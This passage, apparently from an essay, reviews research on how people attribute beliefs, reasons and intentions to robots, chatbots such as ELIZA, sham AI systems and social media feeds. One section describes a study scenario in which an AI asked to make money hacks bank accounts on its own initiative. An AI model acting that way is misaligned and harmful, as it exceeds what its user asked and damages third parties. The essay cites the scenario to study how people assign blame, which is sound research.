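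Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) studied the explanations people give in their own words, whereas a slider offers only explanations that a researcher has written. Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour distinguishes mere causes from reasons. If a man drops a tray because the floor was wet, the wet floor is a mere cause, but if he leaves early because he wants to catch a train, his desire is a reason. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that the evidence suggests people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans, including beliefs and desires.

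Some people go further and credit a robot with beliefs about other minds. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman distracts the robot Pepper and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen percent of the viewers attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about objects around them and have no working model of other minds. If they are right, about one viewer in five credited Pepper with an ability it didn't have.

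### Character and situation

People also tend to attribute one another's behaviour to character or attitudes even when the situation is enough to explain it. This error, called *correspondence bias*, could carry over to machines. In the best-known demonstration, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) gave students essays about Fidel Castro. Even students who knew that the writer had been told which side to take tended to think that the writer held the opinions in the essay.

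A later experiment repeated the test with the robot Pepper. The participants were 231 American adults who all supported legalising medical marijuana. Each watched a one-minute speech for or against legalisation, given by either a graduate student or Pepper. The introduction said either that the speaker had chosen the position or that someone had assigned it. The viewers then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 for opposition to 7 for support.

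Viewers inferred that both the student and the robot, Pepper, held beliefs that matched their speeches, even when the position had been assigned. After speeches against legalisation, viewers thought Pepper was more firmly opposed than the student (average ratings of 2.56 and 3.89, where lower ratings meant stronger opposition). They were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than the student's (4.95 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale). Knowing that the speaker had no choice did not significantly reduce their confidence.

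Pepper was running a script and had no opinion about marijuana, so the viewers were confident about something that didn't exist. But the question asked what the speaker "truly believes", which implied that it believed something. Taking the robot's speech at face value may also be more reasonable than it looks, because Pepper, unlike a student giving an assigned speech, couldn't have privately disagreed with it. People aren't always more confident about robots than about humans. Marchesi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the same acts, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one, performed by a person or by a humanoid robot. The explanations were very similar, but people were less confident about the robot.

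The bias may matter more with a chatbot, because its situation includes any instructions from the company deploying it, and users usually can't see these. Pepper's audience at least had a note telling them the position was assigned.

### Whether people mean it

Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 percent of people said they scold their computers and 73 percent said they curse at them. Few of these people can have thought the computer was listening, and Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require that belief either.

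Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes several things a woman might mean when she says that her robot vacuum cleaner wants to get back to its charger. She may believe that it literally wants to. She may think her sentence is true because of something that isn't mental, such as a routine that starts when the battery runs low. She may be speaking within a kind of story, as people do about cartoon characters, or she may have no view on the matter. Or she may adopt the idea as a tool for predicting where the vacuum cleaner will go, which Datteri compares to accepting a premise for the sake of argument.

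Datteri objects to the common claim that people attribute mental states to robots without believing the robots have them. He argues that attributing a desire to a robot already involves a belief about whether the desire is real. Someone who merely uses the word "wants" may not have attributed anything. He also complains that researchers infer attributions too directly from what people say or choose in questionnaires. The iCub slider is open to this complaint because a respondent who is sure that iCub has no mind may still think "curious" is the better description of a picture.

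To find evidence that doesn't rely on words, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity than predictable ones in only one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is also active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers took this as a sign that seeing a mind in a machine may be more than a metaphor. But the same region is involved in processing rewards and prediction errors, so its activity can't establish what the participants were thinking. The researchers also found correlated activity in other regions associated with thinking about minds, which makes their interpretation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

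In the experiment with the cups, viewers who thought Pepper knew about the deception were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. This suggests that they weren't just speaking figuratively, though people who readily see minds in machines may also readily resent a bad offer. Across the literature, Thellman and colleagues found that self-reports sometimes conflict with behavioural and neurological measures. It is therefore hard to say how many people sincerely believe what they say about machines, or how often they confabulate their explanations.

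### Intentions and blame

People can also attribute an intention to a machine but give that intention little weight. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compared reactions to the same acts performed by people and by machines, and found that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. If this holds generally, an observer may condemn a machine without thinking much about what it was trying to do.

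In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money. The system did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not asked for. Participants rated the AI higher than the user as a cause of the losses (80.4 to 42.2), on blame (78.4 to 45), and on ability to foresee the outcome (67.9 to 38.1). Rating the AI as better able to foresee the outcome comes close to crediting it with knowledge of what it was doing.

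These ratings could reflect how people judged the AI's intentions, since the story says that it chose the harmful means independently. They could also reflect how people judged the outcome, since the AI did the hacking and the victims lost their money. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary what the AI was trying to do while keeping the losses the same. The participants also read a description of the AI's choice, whereas an observer of a real system would have to infer from its behaviour that it had made one.

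### Attribution and accuracy

Most of these experiments measured what people thought about a machine, without a ground truth to compare it with. Some show that a feeling of understanding can be misleading evidence. Waytz and colleagues had 42 people watch videos of a puppy, a sociable robot, a wheeled alarm clock called Clocky and some moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's. They asked participants to think of two of these in human terms and to treat the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The videos were the same under both instructions, and the study did not test participants' predictions.

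The experiment that paid people to predict a robot's actions can't show whether seeing more of a mind in the robot made anyone better at predicting it, because the unpaid participants made no predictions.

People can judge a machine well even when they think about it in human terms. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error, one to clean a room and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. The viewers described the robots' goals, knowledge and decisions, as the questions encouraged them to, and only eight of their 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine-learning mechanisms. Yet their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose with the robots' actual performance. They also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and that the other later overtook it.

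People were less reliable at inferring objectives. In an earlier round of interviews, Hilpert and colleagues showed nine people a program learning to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. One goal the viewers inferred was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but the reward function contained nothing about safety. The program earned its reward only at the exit, and falling into a hole ended the attempt, so it had to learn to avoid holes anyway. The viewers' explanation would have predicted its route quite well. The mistake would have shown only on a different lake. For example, if a hole led straight to the exit, a program trained there with the same reward would learn to jump in.

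## How often do people find reasons in outputs that have none?

A program that fills a shortlist by drawing names at random has no reason for picking anyone in particular. If a recruiter says the program chose Dana for her auditing experience, we know she is wrong without having to trace how the program works. Researchers have used this shortcut since the 1940s. They give people random or faked outputs, let them believe that something sensible produced them, and record how they interpret them.

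### Random advice

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, first ran an experiment with random answers in 1946 and ran a better-known version in the late 1950s. He told ten students that they were helping to explore new forms of psychotherapy. Each student described a serious personal problem to a counsellor in another room, then asked yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor read the answers from a random list. After each answer, the student cut the connection and commented on what the counsellor had said.

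The students took the answers as advice. One asked whether he should keep dating a woman of another religion, and the counsellor said no. He supposed that the counsellor could see trouble coming between the student and his father that the student himself had not noticed. When an answer was puzzling, students looked for a meaning that would fit, sometimes by asking another question to find out what the counsellor had in mind.

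Garfinkel didn't think the students were deluded. He argued that people in any conversation interpret a remark in the light of what came before it and revise the interpretation as more remarks follow. They also assume that the other person is competent and is trying to answer. People interpret a friend's bare "no" in the same way as the students interpreted the counsellor's, and they usually succeed because friends usually have something in mind. This explains how the students arrived at their interpretations, but the interpretations could still be wrong. The student who thought the counsellor had noticed a family problem was wrong about why the counsellor said no.

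People can also find meaning in random output without believing that the system had a reason for it. *Interpretive Cultures* (2026) describes tarot readers who use AI to draw cards, some by asking ChatGPT to run a random-number function. They see the randomness as central to a reading's meaning. Such a reader may interpret a card as a sign that she should call her mother, while knowing that the program didn't choose it for that purpose. Experimenters will therefore overstate how many people are wrong about an output's cause if they count everyone who finds it meaningful as mistaken.

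### ELIZA

Garfinkel later worked with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Many people consider it the first chatbot. In its best-known role, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and replied according to stored rules. The word "mother" might produce a question about the user's family, and a sentence with no keyword might produce "Please go on." Some users thought the program understood them.

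Weizenbaum later called this "delusional thinking" in normal people. Garfinkel thought that ELIZA supplied only half of each exchange and that its users supplied the other half, as people do with one another. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) also attributes the illusion to ordinary interpretation, and argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study it. Weizenbaum deliberately chose the role of a psychotherapist, which let users assume a good reason for any reply, however empty. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to talk about the San Francisco fishing fleet, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about fishing.

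ELIZA's replies had causes that a user could identify correctly. A user who explained a reply by saying "it asked about my family because I mentioned my mother" would have been right, while one who said "it sensed that I was unhappy at home" would have been wrong. Shrager points out that people usually correct mistaken interpretations easily if they turn out to matter. Weizenbaum planned experiments on what users would come to believe about the machine but never ran them, so the famous stories about ELIZA don't include a figure for how many users misread it.

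### A mood meter that moved at random

A much later experiment used something closer to a modern AI product. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge on the screen moved between negative and positive. A caption described it as the output of an algorithm assessing their writing. In fact, the gauge moved at random with each word of more than four letters, and a slight bias made it drift slowly in one direction. Because it didn't react to short words, it seemed to ignore uninformative ones such as "the".

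Participants rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median was 5 ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. Several tested it as they wrote. One reported, "I used 'father' and it went up, obviously thinking family = nice." The same person saw it rise on "trust". If the gauge was equally likely to rise or fall on any word, it would rise on both words a quarter of the time. This participant eventually found through testing that the meter was wrong, but had still given a specific reason for a movement that had none.

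Other participants made excuses for the meter. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to think it could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One of these three said that the writing alone should have produced a nearly neutral reading, but that the week had indeed been hard, as the meter's very negative reading suggested. Hardly any reading could count against the meter for someone who reasons this way, because they can attribute any mismatch with the text to the writer's real feelings.

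The experiment is a demonstration and can't show how often people find reasons in outputs that have none. The first four of the 12 participants were pilot users whom the researchers knew, and the researchers changed the system after each of them. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. The gauge's drift could also match someone's mood by luck. If it was equally likely to rise or fall, a person who had had a bad week had an even chance of seeing it fall, and could then fairly call the reading "slightly accurate". People can also rate a meter as accurate without having a theory of how it works, and Springer and colleagues didn't count how many participants offered one.

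### Controls that did nothing

People can also misjudge what their own actions do to a system. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had a control, even one that didn't work. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible, even if the control changed the feed at random. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2018 study easily explained how unexpected posts still fitted their chosen setting.

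Hsu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale and found a much smaller effect on satisfaction. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a slider with the same label that only shuffled the posts. The sham slider in the 2018 study had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Only 64 of the 226 people with the sham slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent.

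One possible explanation is that the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider let people see more posts. In that case their satisfaction was partly justified. But other findings about imaginary control have also weakened in larger tests. Earlier research had suggested that people who choose their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win than people who are given one, even when the odds are the same. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely had this effect unless it improved the odds. Striking results from a few dozen people may therefore overstate how readily people see a connection that isn't there.

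### An AI assistant that didn't exist

The experiments on sham AI come closer to asking people about reasons, because some record what participants thought the system was responding to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve 20 word puzzles online. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty, and another that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would monitor their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit their stress level. Everyone actually got the same puzzles in random order.

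Afterwards, 255 people rated how well the difficulty had adapted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.30 in the group that expected the system to respond to mistakes, 4.00 in the webcam group and 3.54 in the group that expected no adjustment. People also tended to perceive the particular kind of adjustment the researchers had described. On a scale from 5 to 35, the webcam group rated adaptation to their stress at 19.1 on average, against 15.1 for the group that expected no adjustment. Since 19.1 is still below the scale's midpoint of 20, the webcam story made people less sceptical but didn't convince them on average.

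The story about mistakes was more persuasive. People who had heard it rated adaptation to their performance at 23.5 on average, against 17.4 in the group that expected no adjustment. They could have checked the story by noticing whether an easier puzzle followed each mistake. In a random sequence, one often will, and Kosch and colleagues suggest that these coincidences may have impressed people more than the times when no easier puzzle followed. The researchers had excluded 75 people who misunderstood the instructions, so these figures describe people who had understood the story.

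On average, the sham assistant didn't help people solve more puzzles. In a second experiment, 75 people expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the webcam system and 21 without it, but they solved about 61 percent either way. People who expected to gain more from the system tended to improve more with it, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.28). Other experiments found conflicting effects on performance. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that people did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after researchers told them to expect it to perform poorly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an AI label raised expectations but not results. Changes in expectations or performance don't measure how often people give false explanations, since someone may work faster with a fake assistant without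 having any idea what it is supposed to be doing.

### Kasparov and the random move

An expert can also read too much into a faulty output. In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the game, the computer made a rook move that didn't seem to help its losing position. Frederic Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team, reported that they analysed the alternatives that night and concluded that the computer had probably seen checkmates twenty or more moves ahead and rejected the natural move because that move lost too.

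In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver gave a different explanation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so it played one at random. Silver suggested that the move's apparent depth unsettled Kasparov, who lost the next game and eventually the match. Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him, and his complaints at the time were about the computer's play in the second game.

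Even if the move was random, Kasparov had good reason to think the computer had calculated it. Suppose he believed that one move in a thousand came from a fault, and that a faulty move was fifty times as likely as a calculated one to look this strange. By Bayes' rule, he should still have been about 95 percent sure that the computer had calculated the move. He had also analysed the alternatives for evidence. His mistake therefore seems closer to an ordinary wrong guess than to confabulation.

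### People's explanations of their own choices

Psychologists have better data on how people wrongly explain their own choices. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, 40 percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often pick a cause that sounds plausible, as an outside observer would.

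Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in 1977 with a job application. They varied details about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee in an interview, then asked students to judge her and say which details had affected each judgement. The students' answers closely resembled the guesses of other people who had not judged the applicant. Except for judgements of her intelligence, the answers bore little relation to the real effects. If people judge their own reasons by plausibility, a recruiter explaining a program's choice is doing the same with something less familiar.

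Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but in some trials he used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent when the researchers included suspicions voiced later. Many explained a choice they hadn't made. One said "I like earrings", which couldn't have been the reason because the woman in the photograph this person had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall called the effect *choice blindness*.

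People didn't necessarily invent reasons for the other 74 percent. Some gave vague answers, and others gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen. The figure also may not apply when people explain a machine's choices. People expect to know why they prefer a face, so they find it awkward to say they have no idea, but they can say this about a computer program without embarrassment. On the other hand, because they didn't make the program's choice, they have no memory of making it that could contradict a false explanation.

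### Is there a base rate?

No study supports a general estimate of how often people find reasons in outputs that have none. The closest figure comes from *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), in which a person posed as a conversational AI. When the researchers later asked participants how they thought the system worked, only 13 people (10.4 percent) suspected a human was behind it, usually because of a typing error or a slow reply. Some of the others were very confident in their technical explanations. A programmer, for example, wrote that the bot parsed the user's words and checked them against a database.

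About nine in ten participants failed to identify what had produced the replies. The share who confabulated may be lower, because someone who answered "I have no idea" would also have failed to suspect a human. Participants were asked how the system worked in general, so their answers don't show whether they could explain a particular reply. It was also reasonable for them to believe the researchers, who had said it was an AI.

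Most of the other results aren't proportions of people. The mood meter's median of 5 and the puzzle solvers' average of 4.30 are ratings, which can't be converted into the share of people who held a false belief about the cause. The samples are also often tiny. Garfinkel's counselling experiment had ten students, Springer and colleagues had 12 participants, and a 2024 experiment that presented conjuring tricks as the work of an AI had 21. If half of a random sample of 12 people offered a false reason, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way.

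The rate would also depend on who took part and what they saw. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people read fictitious predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. They found the AI predictions highly believable, and people who believed the astrological ones tended to believe the AI's too. The cover story also matters, since audiences readily accept that a stage mentalist reads minds through advanced psychological skill, even when offered a feasible alternative, but don't accept that explanation for a physical trick. People may find an AI's apparent ability to detect stress plausible in the same way.

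In a 1962 article quoted by Shrager, Weizenbaum mockingly proposed scoring an AI program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by how long they stayed fooled. Almost none of the later research measures that duration, though a false explanation is a bigger problem if it survives a year of daily use than if it lasts for one conversation.

An experiment to measure how often this happens would have to include both systems that have reasons and systems that have none. Suppose that 800 recruiters each see some shortlists along with all the applications. For half of the recruiters, the program follows a rule known to the experimenter, such as favouring rowers, and for the other half it draws names at random. The experimenter tells everyone in advance that some programs choose at random, so that nobody has to suspect a lie to conclude that theirs does. She then asks what, if anything,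 caused the program to select a particular applicant, and makes "nothing in particular" and "I can't tell" as easy to choose as any other answer. Paying recruiters for accurate answers would discourage them from answering playfully or defending the choice on its merits.

The rate would be the share of recruiters in the random group who name a specific feature, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The group whose shortlists follow a rule provides a comparison. If 70 percent name a feature in both groups, recruiters are as ready to explain a random shortlist as one produced by a rule. If 70 percent name one when there is a rule but only 20 percent do when there isn't, they can often tell whether a shortlist follows a rule.

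Some of the recruiters in the random group would have evidence for their answers, because random lists contain patterns. Suppose there are ten unrelated features, each of which half the applicants have. The chance that all five people on a random shortlist share at least one feature is about 27 percent, but it falls to about 1 percent for all ten people on two such lists. The experimenter should therefore vary the number of lists and compare the recruiters' confidence with what Bayes' rule would justify. She would also need many different jobs and programs, since 800 people explaining the same few shortlists would produce a rate for those shortlists only.

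## How accurate are users' theories about recommendation feeds?

Social media users see thousands of posts whose selection they can try to explain. Most large platforms rank posts in roughly the same way. Software predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post, such as by liking it or replying to it. It multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. In 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code and a set of weights. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for reporting the post.

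Suppose the software gives one post a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. Its total is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. Another post has a 2 percent chance of a like, a 4 percent chance of a reply and a 1-in-2,000 chance of a report. Its total is about 0.37, so it ranks first. If the chance of a report were 1 in 1,000, its total would fall to 0.181 and the order would reverse. The user would see the order change but not the numbers behind it.

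Platforms also filter posts, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, and run experiments that give different users different versions of the ranking. Rankings can also depend on strangers' opinions. Facebook explained in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) that it surveyed tens of thousands of people a day and would take their opinions of viral posts into account. A hoax with many comments could therefore drop in a user's feed because other people had said they would rather see something else.

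Users can learn little about how a feed is ranked from watching their own. Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* that every user gets a different feed, that a changed setting may take time to have an effect, and that platforms keep revising the ranking. A user who tries something on Monday and sees a different feed on Thursday can't tell whether her action, her friends' activity or a new version of the software caused the change.

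### Posts that users never saw

Many early Facebook users didn't know that Facebook ranked the posts in their feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked each person whether a friend's public post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5 percent) didn't know that Facebook left posts out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

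The researchers then showed them a program called FeedVis, which listed everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had put in their feeds. This let the researchers check one thing, whether a missing post had existed. Seven people discovered that friends they thought weren't posting had been posting all along. One had thought that a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account. Others had concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them. Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know* quotes the researchers' worry that when a developer adjusts a parameter, "someone somewhere wrongly starts to believe themselves to be unloved".

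These explanations were wrong but reasonable, because a friend who posts nothing looks the same in a feed as one whose posts are hidden. Most people who knew about the filter had found a way to tell the two apart. Twelve of the 15 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and a few of them had checked their friends' own pages. Seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts hidden made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filter.

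Forty people from one area can't establish a national rate. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Hamilton and colleagues reported early survey results suggesting that under 25 percent of regular users knew about the filter, compared with 37.5 percent in the interviews.

Awareness has probably grown since then. Tameez (2021) describes a 2020 survey of 1,010 American adults, which found that the public was largely informed about how platforms such as Facebook and Google work, with gaps between groups. But people can know that a feed is filtered without knowing how. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53 percent of American adults who used Facebook said they didn't understand why certain posts appeared in their feed. Of users aged 18 to 29, 59 percent said they had a good understanding, compared with 38 percent of those aged 50 and over.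 Users rated their own understanding, so some of the confident ones may have been wrong.

### What people believe about the ranking

Researchers call users' informal accounts of how a system works *folk theories*. People build them from experience and hearsay. Eslami and colleagues' 2016 study, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, found ten such theories in interviews with 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists them. According to the "personal engagement theory", the more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts she sees. The "global popularity theory" holds that posts with many likes and comments reach more people. Others thought that Facebook favoured plain text over photographs, gave new friends a boost or picked posts at random. Under the "Eye of Providence theory", Facebook was all-seeing and ultimately unknowable. One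 man thought Facebook had worked out his politics because it showed him friends' very liberal posts.

Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray (2015) asked Facebook users in an open survey question whether they saw everything their friends posted. Some answers described a mechanism, such as Facebook trying to show relevant or popular posts. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds in three studies, the largest with 3,375 people, and used statistical methods to group the metaphors into theories.

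People's theories are vaguer when nobody asks for them. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon stop showing tweets in chronological order, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) analysed 102,827 of their tweets. In a hand-coded sample of about 10,000, only 23 percent expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do. Around seven in ten of those theories were abstract, such as the complaint quoted in the paper's title. In the rest, users expected Twitter to rank tweets by popularity, by its own interests or by what it thought the user would want.

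The protesters were predicting a system they hadn't yet used. DeVito and colleagues call the news report false, though Twitter did introduce an optional feature that week that put selected tweets first. The code Twitter published in 2023 fits the last theory best, because it scores tweets mostly by predictions about the individual user. Only 8 percent of the theories in the hand-coded sample were of that kind. But Twitter had changed the ranking many times by then, so we can't tell from the code who was right in 2016.

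Some theories concern whose posts the feed shows. Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021) and described an "identity strainer theory", the belief that TikTok's algorithm filters out posts connected with marginalised social groups. Some users liked and shared such posts to counteract the filtering they believed was happening. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a 2025 study of Black femme creators, expands this theory to include the belief that the platform places them in stereotyped narratives.

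These studies are good evidence of what users believe and how they act on it, but they rarely test whether the beliefs are true. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) notes that such research is more concerned with users' perceptions than with whether their theories are correct. Hamilton, who worked on the Facebook interviews, writes in The Hedgehog Review's *Toward other Hermeneutics* that the team mainly asked users whether they knew there was a black box and what they thought it was doing. An interview can't establish whether TikTok suppresses anyone. That takes evidence from outside the user's feed, and such evidence exists for a few well-known beliefs.

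### Phones that listen

Many people think their phones listen to conversations to target advertisements. In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 43 percent of American smartphone owners believed that their phone recorded conversations when they hadn't asked it to. People who believe this usually cite an advertisement for something they have talked about but never searched for.

Technical tests have not found phones secretly listening to conversations to target advertisements. In 2018 Elleen Pan and colleagues at Northeastern University ran 17,260 Android apps automatically and examined the data they sent. No app secretly switched on the microphone and sent out a recording, although some sent pictures or videos of the user's screen to other companies. In 2019 the security firm Wandera played pet-food advertisements near two phones for half an hour a day over three days and kept two identical phones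 in a silent room. No pet-food advertisements later appeared on the phones, and the exposed phones didn't use noticeably more data than the others.

Neither test can prove that no phone ever listens. Automated software may not get past a login screen, and an app could transcribe speech on the phone and send only a few words. Jacob Kröger and Philip Raschke argued in 2019 that such eavesdropping would be feasible and hard to detect. The news site 404 Media later obtained marketing material from an American firm, Cox Media Group, for a service called "Active Listening". The company said it used data from third parties and did not listen to conversations. The marketing material is weak evidence that the technology works, but it is a reason not to dismiss the belief that phones listen as absurd.

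Advertisers can also arrive at the same advertisement by using people's locations, purchases, browsing and social connections. If two friends discuss tents over lunch and one of them looks up a tent that evening, an advertising system that links the two may show tents to both. Coincidence accounts for some other cases. Suppose a woman mentions 20 kinds of product in a day and sees 100 advertisements, each equally likely to be for any of 2,000 kinds. On average, one advertisement a day will match something she said, and she will remember it and forget the rest.

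Someone who suspects that her phone listens to her conversations to target advertisements could test this by listing products she has no interest in, talking near her phone about a random half of them, and counting the advertisements she sees for each half. Few people do this. If she concludes from a matching advertisement that companies know a great deal about her, she is right, even if they didn't learn it through the microphone.

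### Hidden demotion

Many users suspect that platforms secretly limit who can see their posts, which they call *shadow banning*. In July 2018 Twitter wrote that it did not shadow ban, defining the term as making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author. In the same statement, Twitter acknowledged that it ranked tweets by "bad-faith actors" lower. Its denial could therefore be true under its own definition even if a user was right to say they were shadow banned, meaning that Twitter showed their tweets to fewer people.

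Erwan Le Merrer and colleagues (2021) checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of restriction, such as being missing from search suggestions. Twitter had sometimes blamed such restrictions on bugs, but the researchers found that restricted accounts tended to interact with each other and concluded that random bugs were statistically unlikely to produce this pattern. In December 2022 the journalist Bari Weiss published internal Twitter material showing that staff could put labels such as "Search Blacklist" and "Do Not Amplify" on accounts.

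TikTok users' suspicions were also partly correct. The German site Netzpolitik reported in 2019 that moderators had limited the reach of videos by people they considered vulnerable to bullying, including disabled, fat and queer users. TikTok admitted this and said the measure had been temporary and wrong. This supports the belief that TikTok held back videos because of who was in them. But human moderators applied the policy, so the admission doesn't support the more specific belief that the ranking algorithm held them back.

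A user who correctly believes that a platform secretly demotes some accounts may still be wrong to think it demoted hers. Suppose the platform demotes 2 percent of accounts, and all of these lose half their views. In the same month, 20 percent of the other accounts also lose half their views, because their posts were dull or their followers were on holiday. A user whose views have halved then has only about a 9 percent chance of having been demoted, so if she attributes the fall to demotion, she will probably be wrong.

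Users also disagree about whom the demotion targets. American conservatives often said that Twitter suppressed them. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied, including the United States. This is strong evidence that the ranking was not generally biased against conservatives. It doesn't rule out labels on individual accounts, and some of the accounts Weiss named belonged to prominent conservatives.

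### Code and test accounts

Published code reveals more about how a feed works than anything users can see, but it isn't complete. Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind its predictions. Readers soon found labels in the code that marked whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Some took this as proof of favouritism. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only used to measure how changes affected different groups, and then removed them. Readers couldn't tell from the code which explanation was right, because a label used for measurement can look the same as one used for promotion in a partial release. Like the 2023 code, the version X published in January 2026 adds up weighted predictions of what the user will do.

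A *test account* lets researchers control what the user does. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, assigned them interests and had them linger on matching videos. Soon, 93 percent of the videos shown to one account that lingered on sad videos were about sadness or depression. The accounts didn't need to like or share anything, so a user who thinks that only her likes shape her feed is wrong. TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real people, whose interests vary. That is a fair objection to the 93 percent figure, but not to the finding that viewing time affects the feed.

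Another of the ten Facebook theories, the "control panel theory", holds that users shape their feeds through settings and by hiding posts. Users can't confirm this from their impressions, since some people feel in control of a feed even when the control does nothing. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers, some of whom had a button that sent YouTube no feedback. Compared with that group, pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Not interested" prevented 11 percent. The theory is therefore true on YouTube, but some buttons have so little effect that a user could easily conclude they are fake.

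Researchers can also look for a change in ranking across many accounts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly 7.9 billion reactions to news organisations' posts as a stand-in for how many people saw them. A single publisher with a falling audience can't tell whether Facebook changed or its own stories became less interesting, but a fall across many publishers at the time of a known algorithm change is much better evidence that Facebook was the cause. Reactions could also fall because the public had tired of news, so the researchers compared reactions with view counts and examined the timing of the fall.

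### How a wrong theory can help

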